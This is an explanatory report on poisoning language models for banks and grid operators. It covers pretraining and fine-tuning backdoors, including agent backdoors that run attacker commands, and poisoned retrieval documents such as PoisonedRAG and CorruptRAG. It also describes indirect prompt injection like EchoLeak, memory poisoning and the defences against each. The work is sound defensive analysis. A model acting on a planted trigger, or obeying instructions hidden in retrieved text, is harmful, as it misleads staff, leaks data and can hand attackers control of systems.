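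| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, adding clean text does not prevent it, and the biggest models are not safer for having more training data. More text may even help the attacker, since a developer who needs more of it has to collect from more places that strangers can write to.

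The difference also affects filtering. Suppose a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 2,500, which one person could manage, whereas one who needed 0.1% of the largest model's text would have to plant about 1.5 million.

In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant than gibberish. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, rather than the number of documents required, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

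### Getting text into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could tamper with training images. Publishers of very large image collections often distribute a list of web addresses rather than the images themselves, and the content at those addresses can change before a developer downloads it. When a web domain expires, anyone can buy it and choose what its old addresses deliver. The team calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60.

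Researchers bought a few expired domains linked from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived, without serving any poisoned content. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of attempts, this made the model misclassify an image they had chosen.

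Wikipedia volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which were taken on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before the snapshot software copied a page would stay in that snapshot after editors had corrected the live article.

Carlini and colleagues also checked two image collections for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose, and found no evidence of it. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a reseller showing adverts. After the team warned the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks, which let a developer detect that a file has changed since it was listed.

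Integrity checks do not catch text that was already false when the dataset's maintainers collected it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where people can add text to pages they do not own. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled web pages. When they inserted comments into copies of such pages, text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed developers' quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that text an attacker tries to add to a random page ends up in the training data.

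At that rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. The true number may be higher, because they didn't post on live websites, some of which block automated comments. They also tested only one developer's filters. Online adverts would not work for attackers, because the usual crawling software does not capture their text.

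### Whether the poison survives later training

Operators rarely use a model straight from pretraining. Developers first fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This might remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data, but experiments have produced conflicting results.

Souly and colleagues tested whether further training could remove a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming pretraining with poisoned text. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Fine-tuning on a small set of German questions with English answers then reduced its success almost to zero. But these examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot write such examples.

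Graf and colleagues planted preferences, such as a liking for one carmaker over another, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%, so in this experiment the poisoning seemed easier to remove from larger models.

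Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse. They built agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and poisoned only the pretraining text. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, which could give the attacker control of the machine. The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and went through three stages of clean training after pretraining. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, and the smallest on 13.1%.

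For the 92.7% figure, a prompt counted as a success if the agent issued at least one malicious command in 32 tries. This is a reasonable way to judge an agent that may encounter the trigger many times, but the chance on a single try is lower. The figure is also for a trigger that occurs naturally in the target's own files. Success fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to get the agent to read.

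The amount of poison was also far greater than in the gibberish experiment. In a separate run with the rare string, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts. At the same document length, a 0.1% share is about 500,000 documents. While 250 documents may be enough to make a model write gibberish, it would be wrong to assume that they are enough to produce a dangerous agent. These results also don't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant for harder behaviours, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text.

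Later training may work best against behaviour it happens to contradict. General chat examples resemble the questions that reveal a brand preference, but they are unlikely to include an agent's trigger, so nothing corrects what the agent learned about it. This can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary clean text also weakened the German backdoor. A bank should not assume that a supplier's safety training has removed the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

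### Medical falsehoods and the tests that missed them

In January 2025, Nature Medicine published the best-known experiment on planted falsehoods, by Alber, Yang and colleagues. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the work, the team simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data led to a "significantly greater risk of medical harm".

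Standard medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, did not detect the poisoned models. General benchmarks did not detect Hu and colleagues' backdoors either. After pretraining, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on these benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between terms, such as a drug and the conditions it treats. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in near real time. That figure doesn't measure how often the check flags correct statements, and staff in a clinic or control room would soon ignore a check that constantly raised false alarms.

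Benchmarks very likely miss poisoning in finance and engineering models too. A test of general banking knowledge will not reveal that a model has learned something false about one payment scheme, just as a medical exam may not cover the one treatment an attacker chose. Operators can add questions on the subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm. These questions help detect falsehoods but do little to detect backdoors, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

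The 0.001% figure does not carry over to other subjects. How much poisoned text it takes to teach a model a falsehood probably depends on how much correct text on the same subject is in its training data. Thousands of articles may contradict a false claim about a common drug, while few public pages discuss the settings of one type of protective relay.

The knowledge-graph check would work for only some outputs in these sectors. A grid operator already keeps equipment ratings in a database, and software could check the assistant's statements about a transformer against those ratings. A bank could do the same with its fees and transaction limits. But whether a payment looks fraudulent is a judgement on the evidence in each case, and no database contains the right answer. The check would therefore not cover the payment-investigation assistant's main output.

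### Company data and the people who can reach it

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of them poisoned to make it switch to German after a trigger. In all three sets, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the backdoor to work more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

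The exact number depends on the training settings. On the smallest set, it fell from 90 to 20 when the team made the parameters change more with each example. The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to accept harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, multiplying the clean data by 100 had little effect on the outcome.

If a utility fine-tunes a model on 100,000 outage records, 90 bad ones would be hard to find by spot checks. A reviewer who read 500 records chosen at random would have a 64% chance of seeing none of the 90. If the 90 were among only 1,000 records, the same review would almost certainly include some of them, though the reviewer would still have to recognise them.

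Several groups of people could reach the training data of a utility or bank:

- **Anyone who publishes on the web** may influence the pretraining of a supplier's model. The bank can't inspect that text.
- **Data suppliers and labelling contractors** may contribute part of a fine-tuning set. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies a small fraction of the examples and has no other access to the training or the finished model.
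- **People who share model components** can bypass the company's data altogether. Developers often publish adapters, small sets of extra parameters that add a skill to an existing model, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that a malicious adapter can bring a backdoor with it.
- **Staff and software vendors** with access to the company's databases can change old records or add new ones.
- **Customers and outside companies** write some of the text themselves, in payment references, emails and the notes on outage requests.

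The last group has less power than it may seem. A customer can put a trigger phrase in a payment reference, but the bank's investigators record whether the payment was fraudulent. An attacker can teach the assistant that the phrase means "release" only if those records show a release, which takes either a dishonest insider or a series of payments that honest investigators had good reason to clear. A bank loses this protection if it fine-tunes on the text of customers' emails without outcomes that someone has checked.

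None of these experiments involved an attack on a real utility or bank. Carlini and colleagues found no real cases in 2023, which is mildly reassuring, but they searched only two image collections for one method of attack. A good backdoor also has no visible effect until someone uses it, and an investigator might then mistake the strange output for an ordinary error.

### Finding and removing poison

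Defenders can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. *GradSentry* (2026) takes the first approach, filtering backdoor examples out of fine-tuning data based on how each example would change the model's parameters.

Filtering is harder when the poison looks like normal writing. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents in ordinary prose worked best, while imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise more easily, worked much less well. They conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. These measures reduce the attacker's chances without anyone having to recognise a poisoned sentence, but only the company that pretrains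 the model can apply them.

A bank's options for dealing with poisoned data after training depend on how it gets its model. The defences that *Evolving Safety Landscape* describes for finished models need a small set of clean data and access to the model's parameters. A bank has that access if it runs an open model on its own computers. If it sends its prompts to a supplier's closed model, it has to rely on the supplier or on testing the outputs. Going back to the supplier's original model removes poison that came from the bank's own fine-tuning data, but poison in the pretraining data may require the supplier to pretrain the model again, at far greater cost.

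For assistants that search documents or use tools, poisoned training data may not be the most urgent threat. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, judges that instructions hidden in the material a model reads are often more pressing. An attacker can email hidden instructions to a bank immediately, whereas poisoned web text has to get past a supplier's filters and has no effect until the next model is trained on it.

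Hu and colleagues show how hard the poison is to remove, and they place more trust in controlling what an agent can do. Whatever the trigger, the attack succeeds only if other software carries out the agent's command. A backdoor in the outage-planning assistant could produce a bad recommendation for the Eastfield transformer, but the assistant's account has no permission to approve the outage. A backdoor in the payment-investigation assistant, however, could place a 24-hour hold on a customer's payment before any investigator had looked at the case.

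## Poisoned and unvetted documents in retrieval

Unlike poisoned training data, a planted document can change an answer as soon as the search index includes it, and the attacker needs no access to the model. The operator can delete the document after noticing it, but by then staff may have acted on the altered answer.

### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the retrieval system splits each document into passages, often about a hundred words long, because a whole manual would take up too much of the prompt. It stores each passage in an index with the list of numbers that the embedding model produces for it. When a question arrives, the system copies the *k* passages with the highest similarity scores into the prompt, where *k* is typically 5 or 10.

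Splitting a document can separate a passage from information that a reader needs. A procedure may have "withdrawn" on its cover, but a passage taken from page 9 won't include that word. Ranking also only compares passages with each other, so the simplest systems return the best *k* passages even if none is a good match. A false passage therefore gets into the prompt most easily when the index contains little else on the subject.

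### The two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out what a planted text has to achieve. The search must return it for the question the attacker has in mind, which they call the retrieval condition. The model must then give the attacker's answer after reading it, which they call the generation condition. For a single planted text, the chance of success is roughly

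P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong answer, given that it is retrieved).

In experiments, the attack worked best when the planted texts contained both the question and a false answer. When the texts were only copies of the question, the search returned all of them, but the attack worked just 3% of the time because they contained no answer. When the texts were short false passages without the question, the search returned about half of them and the attack worked 69% of the time. Putting the question before the false passage raised retrieval to 96% and success to 97%.

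The 97% result came from a database of 2,681,468 clean texts, with five planted texts for each of 100 target questions. The system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed, so an operator who tested it on ordinary questions would have seen nothing wrong.

But the experiment favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so nearly everything the model read was false. On another set of questions, HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 41% when the system retrieved 50 passages instead. Even 41% is high, given that the attacker supplied about a tenth of the text.

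### One planted document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five texts per question is costly and easy to notice. Most of the 50 questions they examined had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so five planted texts would outnumber the genuine ones.

The CorruptRAG attack plants a single poisoned text among the documents a model retrieves from. The text describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as confirmed by the latest data, so that the model will favor it over the accurate passages retrieved alongside. Genuine revision notices use much the same wording, so a filter that looked for that wording would also flag a grid operator's real updates.

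The outcome of a poisoning attack depends heavily on what else is in the database. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on standard question sets, then retested them after adding more texts containing the correct answers. Its starting figures for PoisonedRAG are lower than those originally reported, and the two experiments judged answers differently.

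| Attack | Questions | Success, standard database | Success, with more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG (AK version) | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% |
| CorruptRAG (AK version) | HotpotQA | 99% | 47% |

A transformer rating that appears in twenty documents is harder to falsify than one that appears in a single memo, but one well-written poisoned text still worked about half the time against the larger databases.

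Attack success also depends on the model. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports results for 15 attack scenarios on five models, with success ranging from 46.7% (7 scenarios) for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% (14 scenarios) for Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few for precise rates but enough here to show a real difference. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a single passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and then denies it. No attack was the strongest on all eight models, and each of the five defences they tried let some attacks through.

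Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models may resist poisoned documents better because they check retrieved claims against what they learned in training. If so, the published figures may understate the risk to a bank. A model may have learned who runs a famous company, but it has not learned a small supplier's account number, so it cannot use its training to catch a false one.

*Semantic Chameleon* also tested hybrid retrieval, which usually matches texts by both meaning and exact words. Hybrid retrieval cut the rate at which planted texts came up together from 38% to 0%. The change is small and probably worth making, but if an attacker copies the user's question into the planted text, as in PoisonedRAG, that text would match on exact words too.

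### A false supplier notice

Suppose Harrow Valves supplies one of the bank's business customers and has always used an account ending in 4417. A fraudster emails the bank a notice on a copied letterhead. According to the notice, Harrow has moved to an account ending in 9026, and older letters showing 4417 are out of date. The bank's software indexes incoming letters automatically, so it adds the notice to the same index as the real invoices.

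The fraudster then tricks the customer into sending $84,000 to the new account. The bank's fraud software flags the payment, and an investigator asks the payment-investigation assistant whether Harrow has changed its account. The notice ranks high because it names the supplier and discusses the account. It also gives the model a reason to disregard the invoices. The assistant recommends releasing the payment and cites the notice.

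The investigator still has to approve the release, but now has documentation that makes the fraud look legitimate, which may well be worse than having no assistant.

The false notice can also delay genuine payments before an investigator looks at anything. When another customer pays account 4417, the assistant may treat the account as closed and hold the payment for up to 24 hours.

The bank could prevent much of this by looking up account numbers in a verified supplier register and using retrieved letters only as background. Checking documents before adding them to the index would also help. Permission-aware search, which returns only what the user may read, would not help, because investigators have good reason to read such letters.

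### Old procedures and duplicate copies

The same failures can happen without an attacker. A grid operator's index may contain the 2019, 2022 and 2025 versions of a switching procedure, all of which match a question about switching almost equally well. If old versions outnumber the current one in the prompt, the model may follow them.

Removing duplicates made no difference when Zou and colleagues tested it against their own attack. They looked for duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes that in practice match only if two texts are identical, but each planted text had its own wording. This method would also miss many legitimate duplicates, because a scanned copy of a procedure and the original file rarely match character for character.

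A looser filter that removes near-duplicates can make things worse, because the 2022 and 2025 procedures might differ only in a voltage limit and the filter might keep the wrong one. It is safer to record every document's version and status, attach that status to each passage, and exclude withdrawn material before ranking. This depends on someone keeping the records accurate, which is tedious and easy to neglect.

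### Web pages that nobody has vetted

An assistant that searches the open web takes in pages that nobody at the company has read, and some contain jokes or mistakes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Google's AI search summaries, which suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web content.

In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, claimed that chatbots were repeating falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. A later academic study argued instead that chatbots drew on the network mainly where reliable sources offered little coverage.

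The two explanations call for different remedies. Operators need to block a network of sites if it can outweigh good sources through volume. If it succeeds only where good sources are missing, they should add reliable documents or have the assistant report that it found nothing. The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation, since correct texts greatly reduced the success of most attacks. But it used planted texts in a closed database, so its results can't establish what happened on the web. The explanations also overlap, because flooding the web with false pages has most effect on subjects that few others cover.

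Many questions that banks and utilities ask fall into such gaps. For example, few reliable pages discuss the ownership of a small valve maker or a fault in one type of relay. For such questions, a short list of approved sites is probably better than the open web, even if more searches return no results.

### Hidden instructions and EchoLeak

A document can also carry an indirect prompt injection, which gives the model instructions rather than false facts. An instruction can succeed where a false statement fails, because it can tell the model to ignore the legitimate passages. Xiang and colleagues placed one malicious passage among ten and tested Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on Natural Questions. The model gave the attacker's answer 85% of the time when the passage contained an instruction and 37% of the time when it contained a false statement.

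Instructions can also make an assistant disclose data. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the flaw to a combination of features. Copilot could read both emails from outsiders and the organisation's internal content, it followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and its output could trigger a request to an outside server. In a controlled demonstration, researchers got it to look up data beyond the malicious email and send that data out. The attacker needed no account at the company, and no employee had to click anything.

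Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and said it knew of no attacks on customers that exploited it.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product, Copilot, from February 2024. A phishing email led the assistant to collect sensitive data from the user's inbox, and the data leaked only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but the fix did not prevent EchoLeak, which needed no click.

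The same combination appeared in ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the data came from the supplier's servers, so a company's own network monitoring could have missed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

The payment-investigation assistant reads emails from strangers alongside customers' account histories, so it already has much of what made EchoLeak possible. An attack would also need a route for sending data out, which designs that restrict tool calls can block. That route may be hard to spot. For example, if the outside company that made the request can see the outage-planning assistant's draft comments, a comment could leak another company's data.

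### False notes in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, so a bad document can affect their work even after the operator deletes it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the process as two steps:

- *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ). After session *t*, the software updates the memory *M* using the record of the session, *τ*, which includes the results of tool calls.
- *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). Before each session, it searches the existing memory for notes, *c*, that suit the new task, *x*.

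A planted tool result is part of the session record, so it can enter the memory without the attacker touching the memory software. The attack works only if the system stores the false note, retrieves it later, and acts on it.

Getting an assistant to store a false memory seems to be the easy part of an attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about users. Assistants stored them in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These figures do not include the later steps of the attack, so they are not rates of harm.

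Evidence on the full attack is weaker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an earlier attack with a claimed success rate above 70% on most datasets, but argues that the tests largely used idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack for working only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

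*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that letting agents store and retrieve notes freely helps them with long tasks but exposes them to more attacks, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover agents' memory.

Suppose the payment-investigation assistant had a memory and stored the note "Harrow now uses 9026" after the first case. Deleting the forged email would leave the note in place. The bank would need a record of which document each note came from so it could remove both.

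### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, keeps a planted passage from affecting how the model reads the others. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and software then combines the answers. When the possible answers are fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice question, a majority vote is enough.

Suppose the investigator asks whether Harrow's account ends in 4417 or 9026, and the search returns five passages. The genuine passages all show 4417, and the planted ones all show 9026.

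| Planted passages | Votes for 4417 | Votes for 9026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4417, correct |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9026, wrong |

If *h* honest passages give the right answer and *p* planted ones give the same wrong answer, the vote is right only when *h* is greater than *p*. Honest passages that don't mention the account number don't count. If only two honest passages mention it, two planted ones are enough for a tie. Having so few may be common, since most of the questions Zhang, Chen and colleagues examined had fewer than three relevant texts in the top five.

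Free-text answers, even short ones, need another method because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the passages. Another version adds up the model's next-token probabilities across the passages. Each passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which limits its influence.

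Because of these limits, RobustRAG was mathematically guaranteed to answer between 26% and 38% of short-answer questions correctly when one of ten passages was planted, whatever that passage contained. It did better in tests against specific attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted.

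Without an attack, accuracy on short answers barely changed in most cases and fell from 69% to 62% in the worst case. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. The loss was larger for long answers, with Mistral-7B's score for written biographies falling from 78.4 out of 100 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version. Answers also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

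The method is less suited to the two assistants' questions that require combining passages. For example, the model has to compare the request with the calendar to find out whether the Eastfield work clashes with another outage. Xiang and colleagues tested the method only on questions that don't require combining passages.

A vote also favours old information. If Harrow really had changed its account, four old invoices would outvote the one genuine notice. Voting works best for stable facts that many documents repeat, so the bank would still need the supplier register for account numbers.

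### Filters that discard suspicious passages

Most published defences score each retrieved passage and remove those that look planted. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval. Twelve did not report how often the defence wrongly flagged honest documents at the setting used.

The tests may also have been too easy. At least eight of the evaluations used planted texts that contained the exact target question, as in PoisonedRAG, and a filter can learn to spot that. Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts and changed nothing else. In their set-up, the search still returned 93% of the texts, and the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

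A filter that catches planted texts may also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without defences. The defences prevented some attacks, but for some other questions the attacker's answer appeared only when the defences were in place. A count of prevented attacks would omit these cases.

False alarms can make a filter unusable. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the filters themselves, one rejected 24% of clean passages and another rejected 42%. If the errors were independent, the second filter would let all five clean passages through only about 7% of the time. It could remove the grid operator's current switching procedure and leave the one from 2019.

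## Vetting data and models before use

Staff who vet a document before it is added to the search index can take days and can call the sender to ask whether it is real, while a filter that checks a passage as a user waits for an answer has only a second or two.

Suppose the grid operator receives two files on the same morning. Calder, which made the Eastfield transformer, emails a revised loading guide, which lists how much load the transformer can carry and for how long. An engineer asks to install a language model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. She wants to run it on the operator's own computers so that outage records stay in the building.

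Both files should go into quarantine, a storage area that the assistant can't search and where nothing can run. Staff then check where each file came from. A clerk calls Calder on the number in the operator's supplier records, not the one in the email, and asks whether the company has issued a new guide. For the model, the engineer starts at the developer's website and follows its link to Hugging Face.

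Popular models need vetting too, because popularity is easy to fake. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model that removes personal details from text, and a bank might well want it for cleaning customer emails. In spring 2026 someone published a copy under the account name Open-OSS. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the copy had almost the same description as the original, plus a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. It topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number the attackers probably inflated.

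### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

The fullest official advice on vetting data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including owners of critical infrastructure.

The agencies describe three risks. One is the data supply chain, because an organisation may take in data or models that someone else got wrong or tampered with. Another is maliciously modified data, a heading under which they also put honest faults such as missing labels, statistical bias and duplicates. The last is drift, the gradual mismatch between training data and current inputs. The agencies then recommend ten practices:

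| Practice | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Reliable sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources where possible, and log each item's origin and path through the system |
| Integrity checks | Use hashes to detect changes during storage or transfer |
| Digital signatures | Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision |
| Trusted infrastructure | Verify every request for access, and process sensitive data in isolated environments |
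| Classification and access control | Rank data by sensitivity, and generally give an AI system's output the same rank as its input |
| Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| Secure storage | Use devices that meet a certified encryption standard |
| Privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add statistical noise, or train on local datasets without pooling them |
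| Secure deletion | Wipe drives before reusing or scrapping them |
| Continuing risk assessment | Review data risks regularly and learn from incidents |

Much of this list is about keeping data secret, which is worthwhile but does little against a forged loading guide, because the operator can encrypt and securely store a forgery like any other file. Later in the guidance, the agencies turn to checking content and tell organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in, cross-check its facts and remove inaccuracies as far as they can.

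In May 2025, the agencies suggested that if a dataset contains only a few poisoned examples, developers can add clean training data to outnumber them. That advice looks weaker now, because Souly and colleagues found later that year that doubling the clean text did not stop their attack.

### What a hash and a signature prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and the smallest change to the file produces a completely different code. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

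Calder sends its loading guide with three other files and a manifest, which is a list of the files and their hashes. The operator's software computes each hash again on arrival. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| loading-guide-rev4.pdf | 7c1e…a90b | 7c1e…a90b | Match |
| ratings-table.csv | 51fd…03e7 | e82a…6c14 | Changed |
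| wiring-diagram.pdf | b306…9d52 | b306…9d52 | Match |
| revision-notes.txt | 0f94…c7a8 | 0f94…c7a8 | Match |

The ratings table is not the file that Calder listed. The hash can't show what changed or whether anyone meant harm, since a faulty download would also produce a different hash. Either way, the operator should reject the package and ask for a fresh copy.

An attacker who can alter the ratings table in transit can probably alter the manifest too, and then all four hashes would match. A digital signature closes that gap. Calder holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes the manifest's hash, *h*, and combines it with the private key:

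*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

The operator computes *h* from the manifest it received and runs Verify(public key, *h*, *s*). The check succeeds only if someone signed this exact manifest with Calder's private key. The operator must get the public key from somewhere other than the email, or an attacker could send his own public key with a signature that matches it. The NSA and its partners suggest using certificate authorities, which vouch that a key belongs to a particular company, and recommend signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

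### When a signed document is false

Suppose revision 3 of the guide allowed the transformer to run at 115% of its rated load for two hours, and a Calder employee mistakenly typed 150% into revision 4 before signing it. Every hash would match and the signature would be valid. The checks would also pass if a thief had signed the file with Calder's stolen key, or if a dishonest employee had chosen the number. The agencies likewise note that content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits, don't establish whether the content is true.

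Someone who knows the equipment therefore has to read the document. The quickest useful review is to compare it with the previous revision and ask Calder about every limit that changed. The reviewer should also check the text that software extracts from the file. White text on a white background is invisible on the screen, but it would still be passed to the model and could contain instructions.

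Software can help by flagging anomalies, which is easy for numbers. A rule that flags any rating more than 10% above the previous revision would catch the 150% rating, which is 30% higher. The NSA and its partners recommend similar screening for training data, with algorithms that remove statistically unusual records. They give no detection or false-alarm rates and describe filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor".

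Screening prose is harder because poisoned text can read like ordinary writing and filters can reject many clean passages, as Kumar and Sahaym found. A utility's unusual records may also be its most valuable. Records of a once-in-twenty-years ice storm look odd in the outage archive, but the assistant needs them. Sending odd records to a person for review is safer than deleting them.

Synthetic data, which software generates to imitate real records, needs its own check. The NSA and its partners recommend enlarging a training set with slightly altered copies of real examples. CISA and its partners warn in the OT guidance against depending on generated data. The two positions are compatible, because small amounts can help while heavy reliance hides gaps. If the archive contains two failures of a certain breaker, a generator can turn them into 500 records, but all 500 will resemble those two.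 A test set from the same generator will have the same gap, so the model will score well despite it.

An operator can also create synthetic data without meaning to. If the outage-planning assistant's draft comments go into the archive, next year's searches will return them as past practice, including the wrong ones. The operator should keep generated text out of the index unless a person has approved it, and should label any approved text as generated.

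### Labels, approval and withdrawal

Once the reviewer is satisfied, she fills in a label for the loading guide. The label records the source, the person at Calder who confirmed it, the file's hash, the revision it replaces, the equipment it covers and its sensitivity. Software moves the file from quarantine to the index only after someone other than the reviewer approves the label.

The label also needs an expiry date. A loading guide might be valid for two years and a temporary switching instruction for two weeks. When the date passes, the index drops the document unless its owner renews it. Coordinators will sometimes be frustrated when a search finds nothing, but using an out-of-date limit could do more damage.

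These labels form a provenance record, and an insider might want to edit it afterwards. The NSA and its partners recommend an append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but not change old ones. A simple version links the entries by their hashes:

*e*ₙ = Hash(record *n*, *e*ₙ₋₁)

Changing record 40 changes *e*₄₀, which then no longer fits *e*₄₁, and the same happens with every later entry. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recompute all of those entries, so a second party should keep a copy of the latest hash. The agencies also advise checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the data.

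The record is useful when Calder withdraws revision 4, because the operator then has to find every copy, including passages in the index, notes in an agent's memory and examples in a fine-tuning set. The operator can delete the passages and notes in minutes, but has to retrain any model fine-tuned on the wrong limit. It should also keep the withdrawn file's hash so that the software refuses the file if someone sends it again.

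### Text from the web

Few utilities will collect web text themselves, but the language models they buy were trained on it. The NSA and its partners divide web-scale data into three kinds and give different advice for each.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, which are open to the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. The agencies estimate that effective poisoning often costs about $1,000. They advise list compilers to publish a hash for every item, and developers to discard any download that doesn't match its hash. This also discards pages that their owners updated honestly, but the protection seems worth that loss.

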